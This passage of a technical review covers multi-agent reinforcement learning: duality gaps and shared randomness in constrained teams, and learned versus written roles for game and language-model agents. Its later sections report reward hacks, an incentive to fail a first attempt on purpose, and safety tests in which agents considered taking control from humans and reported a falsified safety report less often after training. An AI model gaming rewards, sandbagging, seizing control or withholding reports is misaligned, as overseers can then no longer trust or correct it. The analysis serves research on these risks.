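| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.34 | (1, 1), which earns 3 |

No penalty makes the policy that earns 3.09 the best one for the team. At a penalty of about 1.59, neither agent can improve on that policy alone, but this equilibrium is unstable. If both agents become slightly more likely to choose action 2, or both slightly less likely, the reward after the penalty rises, so training moves them away from that policy.

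A multiplier that adjusts during training does not solve the problem. If the agents find the best joint policy for each value of the multiplier, the multiplier stays near 1 and the team switches between (1, 1) and (2, 2). The cost averages 1/2 over training, but the policy in use when training stops either breaks the limit or earns only 3. Agents that improve only their own policies may behave differently. If they start at (2, 2), neither has a reason to leave until the multiplier passes 2. Once they move to (1, 1), they stay there even if the multiplier falls back to 0, because an agent that switches alone reduces the reward from 3 to 2.

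### What a shared coin is worth

If a shared coin flip selects either (1, 1) or (2, 2) for both agents, the team earns an average reward of 3.5 at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. This reward equals the dual value, so no other way of choosing could earn more within the budget. The table compares the best reward with and without a shared coin when the expected cost must equal a given amount.

| Expected cost | Independent choices | Shared coin |
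|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.52 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the agents randomise with a shared coin, their reward rises in a straight line from 3 to 4 as the budget grows, and a penalty weight of 1 matches the slope. Agents that randomise independently sometimes choose mismatched actions, so their rewards fall below the line. In this game, a budget below 4/9 does not raise their best reward, which they get by always choosing (1, 1).

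The same reasoning applies to any team that observes the full state and shares one reward and one cost, provided that some joint policy keeps the cost strictly within budget. Once the penalty per unit of cost is fixed, the team faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal deterministic policy. Independent agents can carry out that policy, so the dual value is the same whether or not they share a source of randomness. If the team can choose its joint action as a single agent would, strong duality holds, and the dual value is the most reward the team can get within budget. The gap of 0.41 is therefore the extra reward that coordinated choice makes possible.

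As early as 2004, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues studied teams with limits on expected resource use. They pointed out that adding agents to a constrained Markov decision process is not enough to model a team, because the model must also resolve the miscoordination that randomised policies cause.

Knowing more about teammates does not replace a shared source of randomness. In the method of Dai and colleagues, each agent's policy depends on its neighbours' states and policy parameters, but the agents still draw their actions separately. Two agents that knew each other's action probabilities exactly would still mismatch in the game above.

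Agents can share a coin without communicating during a run. They could receive the same list of random numbers before they start, or read them from a common signal. In this game, they would also have no reason to deviate from the coin's result. An agent assigned 2 would reduce the reward from 4 to 2 by choosing 1, and one assigned 1 would reduce it from 3 to 2 by choosing 2.

Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) extends the idea to agents with constraints, requiring that no agent can gain by changing its behavior alone without violating its constraints. The paper proves that such equilibria exist under much weaker conditions when all agents share constraints than when each has its own.

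With the coin, the team stays within the budget only on average, as with any limit on expected cost. In half of all runs, the team chooses (2, 2) and incurs a cost of 1, twice the budget.

### A growing penalty in the depot

Suppose the depot's owner limits how often the two robots may choose the same job. If A fetches with probability p and B with probability q, they match with probability:

m = 1 − p − q + 2pq

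The reward is 10(1 − m). After a charge of λ per match, the rate at which A's expected reward changes as p increases is:

(10 + λ)(1 − 2q)

This is zero when q = 1/2, however large the penalty is. If both robots flip fair coins, they match half the time. If the owner tolerates matches in only 10 per cent of cases, the multiplier keeps rising and the penalty grows without limit, but neither robot has a reason to change. The table gives the rate for different values of q.

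| B's probability of fetching | Rate for A, no penalty | Rate for A, penalty of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 0.60 | −2 | −20 |

A larger penalty strengthens an existing imbalance but can't create one. In practice, robots with separate policies rarely stay exactly balanced, because they estimate these rates from noisy samples. Fu and colleagues proved that small improvements then lead them to a division of labour. A high penalty can speed this up, but chance still determines which robot gets which job.

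When the robots share a policy and receive identical inputs, they make the same choice at least half the time. They match least often when each robot picks either option with equal probability. The penalty now pushes them towards that policy and keeps them there, so no multiplier can bring the match rate within a limit of 10 per cent.

Penalizing one robot more than the other for matching does not help. If the penalty per match is 80 for A and 20 for B, both rates are still zero when the robots flip fair coins. Unequal penalties do help if they are for leaving the depot unguarded, which happens with probability pq, because each robot can make this less likely by guarding more, whatever the other does. Equal penalties shift both robots towards guarding by the same amount. Under unequal penalties, like the learned shares of Cao and colleagues, the robot with the higher penalty shifts more,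 and the other then gains by fetching. A bonus to one robot for fetching breaks the tie in a similar way.

Unlike the game of Alatur and colleagues, the depot has no gap between the primal and dual values, because "A fetches and B guards" earns 10 with no matches. The depot is difficult because two policies are equally good and the penalty doesn't favour either.

A limit on wear would create a gap between the dual value and the most that independent robots can earn. Suppose fetching wears out the robots, so each may fetch at most half the time on average. If they choose independently, with fetch probabilities p and q of at most 1/2, they earn at most 5. If a shared coin flip decides which robot fetches and which guards, they earn 10 and stay within both limits. The dual value, which is the bound given by the best penalty, is also 10, so robots that choose independently can earn at most half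 of it.

### Taking turns, and a theorem for decentralised teams

If the robots work many shifts, they can also meet the wear limit by alternating jobs, which requires only a clock and an agreed schedule, not a coin. Repetition might therefore remove the gap, and a 2023 theorem appears to cover this case. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state that strong duality holds for decentralised teams over an infinite horizon with discounted costs, even when the agents see different things and randomise independently. The theorem requires a finite number of actions, countably many possible observations, bounded constraint costs and a limit on how good the objective can get.

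If the agents repeat the game of Alatur and colleagues forever with discount factor γ, round t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, counting from t = 0 and scaling the weights to add up to 1. To earn 3.5 within a budget of 1/2, the team must never mismatch, and the rounds in which it plays (2, 2) must have a total weight of exactly 1/2.

If γ = 1/2, the first round has weight 1/2, so the agents can play (2, 2) once and (1, 1) in every later round. For larger γ, they can play (2, 2) whenever this does not take the total weight of the (2, 2) rounds above 1/2, and (1, 1) otherwise. With γ = 0.9, they play (2, 2) in the first six rounds, (1, 1) in the next five, (2, 2) in the twelfth, and so on. The total reaches 1/2 in the limit because no round has more weight than all later rounds combined, which holds whenever γ is at least 1/2.

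This fails for every discount factor γ below 1/2, so a gap remains there. For example, if γ = 0.4, the first round has weight 0.6 and all later rounds share 0.4. Playing (2, 2) in the first round exceeds the budget, and waiting leaves too little weight to reach 1/2. Randomising in the first round does not help, because independent agents would sometimes mismatch. If they don't randomise in that round, it produces no random outcome that they could later use as a shared coin.

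A small change to the game produces a gap at every discount factor. In the changed game, the agents play once and then move to a final state where no action has a reward or cost. This is still an infinite-horizon problem, and it meets all the conditions of the theorem. The team can also stay strictly within budget by playing (1, 1). Only the first round counts, so the primal value is still 3.09 and the dual value is still 3.5. The theorem is therefore false as stated for agents that randomise independently.

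The proof makes an error about convexity. It uses a minimax theorem, which allows the order of maximising and minimising to be swapped if averaging any two of the team's options gives another option. Khan and Subramanian let each agent draw its own policy at random, independently of the others. "Both always choose 1" and "both always choose 2" are options of this kind, but their average is the shared coin, which independent draws cannot produce. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, a longer paper from later in 2023, repeats the same theorem and argument and builds a learning algorithm on them.

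The version that Khan and Subramanian presented at a control conference that December, *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, changes the problem. The team now jointly draws a policy for every agent before the first step, and each agent then follows its own. This gives the agents shared randomness, and averaging such draws gives another such draw, so the proof works. The change removes the conflict, though the paper does not describe it as a correction. Strong duality holds for decentralised teams that can randomise together at the start, but it can fail without that joint randomisation.

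*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) makes a similar claim under the extra condition that each agent can keep the team's cost below the limit by some fixed margin, whatever the other agents do. The game of Alatur and colleagues meets this condition, because either agent can bring the cost to 0 by choosing action 1. The game still has a gap of 0.41, so the condition does not ensure strong duality for independent policies.

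The algorithm that Feng and colleagues propose returns the joint policy from a randomly drawn training round, rather than a single trained policy. If all the agents use the same draw, they are again relying on shared randomness. In the counterexample, training can alternate between (1, 1) and (2, 2). The draws then respect the budget on average, but many of the individual policies violate it.

Multipliers can still be useful for teams despite these results. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers obtained good experimental results with them, though without guarantees. Long tasks give agents many chances to take turns, and there is no gap when a shared coin would not raise the reward the team can earn within its budget. A designer who relies on a multiplier should measure the cost of the final policy, because the average cost over training can be within budget even when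 the final policy exceeds it.

### Improving one agent at a time

Alatur and colleagues propose to give up the single price for the whole team and let agents improve in turn. Their method applies to constrained Markov potential games, in which one function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as an agent's own return when that agent changes its policy. Teams with a common reward are a special case. The algorithm, called coordinate ascent, works as follows:

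1. The agents start from a joint policy that respects the limits.
2. Each agent works out a nearly optimal policy for itself, assuming that the others keep theirs and that the team must stay within the limits.
3. The agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy, and the others keep their old ones.
4. The agents repeat this until none can gain more than ε/2.

In the second step, the agent faces a constrained single-agent problem, where strong duality holds and a multiplier can be used safely. MACPO also updates agents in sequence, but each agent's cost in MACPO depends directly only on its own action, while the limits here may apply to combinations of actions.

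The result is an ε-Nash policy, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy within the limits. Every accepted change raises the potential by more than ε/2. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the potential of n agents over H steps can rise by at most nH, so the algorithm stops within 2nH/ε rounds, or 240 rounds for two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1. The team stays within the limits throughout. Alatur and colleagues warn that allowing even slight violations along the way could leave the agents stuck at a policy that breaks the limits.

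The guarantee does not ensure that agents find the best policy. In the paper's counterexample, agents that start at (1, 1) stay there and earn a reward of 3. Every pair of probabilities with pq = 1/2 is also a Nash policy, with rewards from 3 to 3.09, and the starting point determines which one the agents reach.

Taking turns can break the tie in the depot. If the depot must never be left unguarded, the robots can start with both guarding. Either would gain 10 by fetching, so the algorithm picks one arbitrarily to fetch, and the other then has to keep guarding. But if the limit allows the robots to choose the same job half the time and they start by flipping fair coins, neither can gain by changing its behavior alone. The algorithm then stops immediately with a reward of 5, which satisfies its guarantee.

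Alatur and colleagues tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid, where two agents travelled from the same corner to a target and were allowed to collide with probability at most 0.1. The agents started with no collisions and ended with a collision rate close to the limit. Solving the dual problem directly could instead return a policy under which they always collided once.

Safe starting points can be hard to find. With a single limit, the designer can look for the joint policy with the lowest cost. This policy needs no randomness, so it splits into one policy per agent. But the search covers all joint actions, which grow exponentially in number with the size of the team. The search is easier if the agents move independently and their costs add up, because each agent can then minimise its own cost.

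Learning without a known model also takes a lot of data. If the agents can query a simulator about any state and action, the main term in the sample bound grows as H⁸/(ε³ζ²), where ζ is the margin by which any agent can keep the team within the limit, whatever the others do. If they must explore safely in the real environment, the bound grows as H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), where c is a similar margin no larger than ζ. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by about 8 and the second by about 32.

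Requiring a positive margin also excludes some simple problems. In the depot with a 10 per cent limit on matching jobs, a robot whose partner chooses by flipping a fair coin cannot bring the match rate below one half, so these learning guarantees do not apply.

Agents that take turns must coordinate during training, because only one may change its policy at a time. Feng and colleagues report that Jordan, Barakat and He removed this requirement in 2024 with an algorithm in which agents learn independently. That algorithm is also designed to find a Nash policy. The coin-flipping robots already have one if the owner tolerates their matches.

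## Should roles be written or learned?

A written rule of one line is enough to divide the work between the depot's two robots. With dozens of agents, the designer must also decide what the jobs are, how many agents each job needs and when an agent should switch jobs, and may get any of these wrong.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) argue in *ROMA* that predefined roles prevent a team from adapting to an uncertain environment. Without any roles, they add, a policy shared by all agents must contain every skill the team needs, while agents with separate policies can't learn from others that do similar work. They propose letting roles form during training, so that agents with similar roles share what they learn.

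### Roles that form during training

In ROMA, a role is a point with three coordinates. A network maps the agent's current observation to a normal distribution, and the agent draws its role from that distribution. A second network turns the role into the parameters of the agent's own value function, so agents with nearby roles tend to act alike.

This alone does not make the roles meaningful, so the training loss has two extra terms:

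L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D

L_TD is the usual error in the value estimates, which ROMA combines in the same way as QMIX. L_I is low when an agent's past behaviour predicts its role well, which discourages erratic changes of role. L_D compares agents in pairs. Either one agent's role must fit the other's past behaviour, or a learned measure must rate the two as behaving differently. It also penalises high difference ratings so that the team does not split into more roles than it needs.

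In a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, the roles changed with the situation. At the first step they depended on each unit's position, which helped the team form an arc facing the enemy. By the eighth step they depended on health, and the healthiest units moved forward to draw fire away from the injured. On a map with three types of unit, the medical unit's role had become distinct from the others after 6 million training steps, and the team had begun to win. The roles of the two types of soldier then became distinct from each other as well, and the win rate rose further.

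ROMA outperformed QMIX, COMA and three other algorithms of the time on the maps that Wang, Dong and colleagues presented. Its designers did not write any roles, but the two extra terms gave agents a strong incentive to specialise. Without those terms, the team never won on the map with the medical unit, and it did worse than plain QMIX on two of the three maps in this comparison.

### A mask that the team learns

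Later that year, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, defined roles as sets of permitted actions. Their method finds and uses these sets as follows:

1. The agents act for 50,000 steps while a network learns to predict how each action affects the agent's next observation and the team's reward.
2. A clustering algorithm groups actions with similar effects. Each group becomes the action set of one role, and actions that fit no group go into all of them.
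3. At regular intervals, a role selector gives each agent a role based on that agent's own history.
4. Until the next selection, the agent chooses only from its role's actions.

The last step is an action mask whose contents are learned in training. On a StarCraft map where six units face 24 identical enemies, each unit has 30 actions, including one attack for each enemy. The clustering produced three clear groups: attacks, moves towards the enemy and moves away from it. With six agents and three roles, the role selector has only 3⁶ = 729 role assignments to search, compared with 30⁶ = 729 million joint actions.

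RODE had the best results on 10 of the benchmark's 14 maps, including all nine rated hard or super hard. It usually learned more slowly than other methods on the five easy maps, which required less exploration. When Wang, Gupta and colleagues gave each role a random set of actions, RODE did no better than QMIX. Giving each role fewer actions was therefore not enough, and the actions had to be grouped by what they do. A policy trained with six units also won half its games on new maps with three times as many units, without further training.

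RODE roles don't work as safety rules, because their action sets together contain every action and an agent can take any of them by switching to the right role. A designer who wants to forbid an action still has to add a mask for it.

The depot's problem also arises when agents choose roles. Wang, Gupta and colleagues note that agents choose their roles at the same time and may all decide to attack the same type of enemy. Their method coordinates these choices using QMIX's way of combining values, which cannot represent the depot's payoffs. All agents share one deterministic role selector, so two robots with identical inputs would always take the same role.

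### Roles that change during a task

RODE lets an agent change roles during a battle, but the action sets stay fixed after the initial clustering. *R3DM* (2025) argues that fixed sets hinder coordination. Its method rewards agents when their expected future behaviour differs between roles. The earlier successors to RODE that it discusses include LDSA, which learns subtasks and assigns them to agents dynamically, and ACORM, which learns roles by contrasting patterns of behaviour.

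In *Structured Diversification Emergence via Reinforced Organization Control and Hierarchical Consensus Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) also let agents change their groups. Each agent chooses which of its nearest neighbours to join, and two agents are linked if either chooses the other. Agents connected by a chain of links form one team, so if A chooses B and B chooses C, all three are on the same team. Each team then follows a learned intention, and training encourages different teams to have different intentions. The researchers report better exploration and cooperation than leading methods of the time on four large tasks.

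Li and colleagues also criticise ROMA because nothing guarantees that different role points produce different policies. Their own method adds a reward meant to keep groups stable, but the published formula gives more reward for larger changes to the groups, so it has the intended effect only if its weight is negative.

### A lead agent that writes the roles

Designers usually assign roles to language-model agents in a prompt, such as "you are the verifier". They also give each agent certain tools and may reward it for certain results. An agent can fail to follow its prompt, but it can't use a tool it doesn't have, so withholding a tool works like an action mask.

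In the system described in *Avalon-M1*, a lead agent called the CEO writes role descriptions for up to eight specialists, decides which tools each may use, and can hire or dismiss them at any time. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, so they differ only in their instructions, tools and accumulated context. They work in shared files and communicate through a message board.

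The organisation receives one reward for the task. Training applies the same advantage to every token the agents wrote, without estimating each agent's contribution. A deadline encourages the agents to work in parallel, and a penalty discourages the CEO from hiring fewer specialists than its budget allows.

Over 200 training steps, lead roles in software-building tasks rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of hires. Plans that divided the program into components, one per agent, fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while plans in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 per cent. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

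The researchers compared the eight-specialist organisation with three alternatives that used the same trained model: a single agent working normally, a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the whole organisation, and eight agents that worked without communicating before the model selected one of their answers. The table gives scores in per cent for four of the benchmarks.

| Task | Organisation | Single agent | Single agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
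|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 37.0 | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 39.0 | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 28.0 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 41.6 | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The organisation beat the normal single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Most of this gain came from more computation, since the single agent that worked longer recovered about four fifths of it on the benchmarks where the organisation had led. Across 14 benchmarks, the organisation's average score was less than a point higher than the eight separate agents' average. Its clearest advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the longer-working agent's estimated time and just over half the separate agents' estimated time.

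Training seems to help models use the organisation. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, were not trained in this setup, and each scored lower as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Unfamiliar tools may explain part of this. The researchers did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same computing power for comparison, or test an organisation with roles written by a person.

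### A reward for each role

In *UnityMAS-O* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the designer defines the roles and the agents learn to perform them. The designer sets out a workflow, such as planner, coder and reflector, and chooses which roles share a model. Each role can have its own reward, based on its own output, the current round or the final result.

The framework allows separate rewards but does not require them. In two of its search workflows, every agent's reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for badly formatted output. The coding workflow's rewards vary by round. A planner and a coder produce a program, and a testing tool measures the share of tests it passes. If some tests fail, a reflector comments and the team tries again, for at most three rounds. The first-round planner and coder receive the first test score, s₀. The reflector and the second-round planner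 and coder each receive the improvement, s₁ − s₀, and the third round works in the same way.

The share of new problems for which the program passed every test rose from 25.5 to 68.6 per cent with models of 4 billion parameters, and from 29.0 to 73.8 per cent with models of 8 billion. The number of rounds the teams needed fell from about 2.5 to between 1.7 and 1.8. These figures compare each team's performance before training with its best result during training. Chen and colleagues did not train the same team with a shared reward, so we can't tell from these results whether separate rewards helped.

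Their search experiments also suggest that designers can guess wrong about which roles will help. In one workflow, one agent broke the question into searches and another answered it. A second workflow added an agent to extract evidence from the search results, and its best score was lower in all ten comparisons, across two datasets and five model sizes. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, the 7-billion-parameter team scored 0.486 with the extra role and 0.523 without it. However, a five-role workflow that searched repeatedly scored 0.573, so more roles were not always worse.

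### How agents can game team rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research up to May 2026, divides the rewards for teams of LLM agents into eight families. Some depend on how the team organises its work, such as how well the lead agent splits the task, which gives agents something to pursue besides the result. The hiring penalty in Avalon-M1 has this weakness, since a CEO can avoid it by hiring specialists it doesn't need.

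Rewarding improvement can encourage a model to fail at first. Suppose one model plays all three roles in the coding workflow and is trained to maximise the undiscounted sum of their rewards. If its first program passes every test, the planner and coder earn 1 each, for a total of 2. If the first program fails every test and the second passes them all, the planner and coder earn nothing for the first attempt but 1 each for the second, and the reflector also earns 1, for a total of 3.

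Chen and colleagues avoided this in their coding experiments by using a separate model for each role, so the reflector benefits from a low first score but can't influence it. They did train one search team on a single shared model with a similar rule for improvements. It scored almost the same as a team with separate models (0.522 against 0.529), but we can't tell from the final scores whether the first answers were worse than necessary.

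A single reward for the final result removes this incentive, but agents can still exploit flaws in how the environment measures success. The reward hacks listed in *Avalon-M1* include leaked reference answers, lookup tables and constant answers. A shared reward also spreads credit across the agents, as Zhang points out, and may not reveal whether starting another agent was a good decision. Of the 84 works in the survey's collection, only one explicitly estimated how much a single message had contributed to the result. None used an explicit reinforcement learning method to train the decision about when to stop.

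### Written and learned roles in the same test

*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares written and learned roles directly. In teams of three, agents took turns searching documents to answer questions that require several facts. To learn roles, ExRole describes each turn in recordings of earlier teams with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent has searched so far. A network learns to predict the agent's next action, whether the agent will find useful evidence and how much reward the team will earn. ExRole then clusters the turns by these predictions, and each cluster becomes a role.

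People still wrote part of these learned roles. The software matches each cluster to one of four templates (researcher, coordinator, verifier or analyst), and the template supplies the instructions in the agent's prompt. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two question sets.

| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned roles | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| No roles | 20.0 | 38.0 |
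| Random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Learned roles, mismatched | 8.5 | 42.3 |
| Single agent | 16.5 | 36.5 |

Hand-written roles did worse than no roles on both sets, which supports the claim that designers guess wrong. But the experiment tested only one version of the written roles, and a better one might have done well. The results for mismatched roles are harder to explain, since teams with them did worst on one set but beat every team without learned roles on the other.

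Liu and colleagues used the same base model, actions and test procedure for all these teams, but they mention a common training objective only for two versions of ExRole. Some of the advantage may therefore come from training rather than from the roles. R1-Searcher, a single agent trained specifically for search, scored 47.5 and 64.5 on the same benchmarks, although it used a different base model.

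Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, let roles change within written limits. Their system, SERO, keeps a pool of role descriptions, and during training a controller proposes adding or removing one. SERO blocks any change that would break one of five requirements:

- The pool must cover every necessary skill.
- Agents must be able to use one another's messages.
- An agent must be available to check the draft when the workflow includes a repair step.
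- One protected agent must give the final answer.
- The answer must have the required format.

SERO keeps a change that passes these checks only if the team's score on the current task improves. This resembles the contract selector of Adalat and colleagues, which used rewards to choose only among certified contracts.

SERO averaged 45.6 across planning, olympiad and table problems with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 44.1 for the best fixed team. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it averaged 66.5 against 61.0, but with Qwen3-8B a fixed team scored higher, at 40.5 to 39.8. With the first two models, changing roles at random did worse than keeping them fixed. Changing roles therefore helps only with a good way of deciding which changes to keep.

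The StarCraft experiments did not compare learned roles with written ones. ROMA was tested only against algorithms without explicit roles, and RODE was tested against those algorithms and ROMA. Soulé and colleagues compared agents given written roles with agents given no specification, but not with agents that learned their roles. A fair test would train the same agents for the same time, once with masks an expert wrote for each role and once with masks from RODE's clustering. It would also include the expert's work in the comparison.

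### Rules, failures and responsibility

Written roles have a clear advantage when agents must obey a rule. MOISE+MARL's strictest masks made it impossible for agents to leave their roles. ROMA and RODE, which learn roles, don't guarantee this, and a language model can ignore a role given in its prompt.

The safety tests in *Avalon-M1* suggest that forbidding an act and requiring one can turn out very differently. In 300 runs, no agent took control from a human committee, although most considered it. At every checkpoint, at least 99 per cent of agents in another test refused to sign a falsified safety report. But the agents became less likely to tell a human about such problems:

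| Test | Early in training (step 50) | Lowest level | End of training (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to take control: runs with a report | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Pressure to join a cyberattack: runs with a report | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Falsified safety report: agents who reported it | 68% | 36% | 53% |

In MOISE+ terms, the agents obeyed their prohibitions but neglected their obligation to report. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this.

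Learned roles look more promising when the team or the task changes. ROMA's roles adjusted as units died in battle, and RODE's policies worked in larger teams. Avalon-M1's CEO can replace a specialist during a task, while MOISE+MARL has no procedure for reassigning a broken robot's job. Liu and colleagues gave the same role to different agents and found that behaviour depended more on the role than on the agent, which suggests another agent could take over a role. None of these experiments compared how matched teams with written and learned roles perform after an agent is disabled, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

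Flexible assignment can also fail because an agent refuses the job. In one Avalon-M1 test, two of eight crew members had to sacrifice themselves so that the air would last for the others. The crew could draw lots to choose them, like the dispatcher's coin in the depot. In 2 of 30 runs at the end of training, most of the chosen agents refused, nobody else volunteered and the air ran out.

A person can read a written role to learn what an agent is supposed to do. ROMA's coordinates are much harder to read, and Wang, Dong and colleagues had to watch the battles to interpret them. RODE's roles are easier to understand because a person can list their actions. ExRole's descriptions also matched differences in behaviour. Its researcher agents searched in 96.6 per cent of their turns, and its verifier agents in 61.3 per cent.

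Avalon-M1's organisations leave a detailed record of who did what. When one team built a chess program, its lead engineer reported about 120 remaining test failures and named the teammate responsible for each group. Job titles were a less reliable guide to the work each member did. Lead engineers used tools for building software twice as often as other specialists and spent 6.5 per cent of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for the others.
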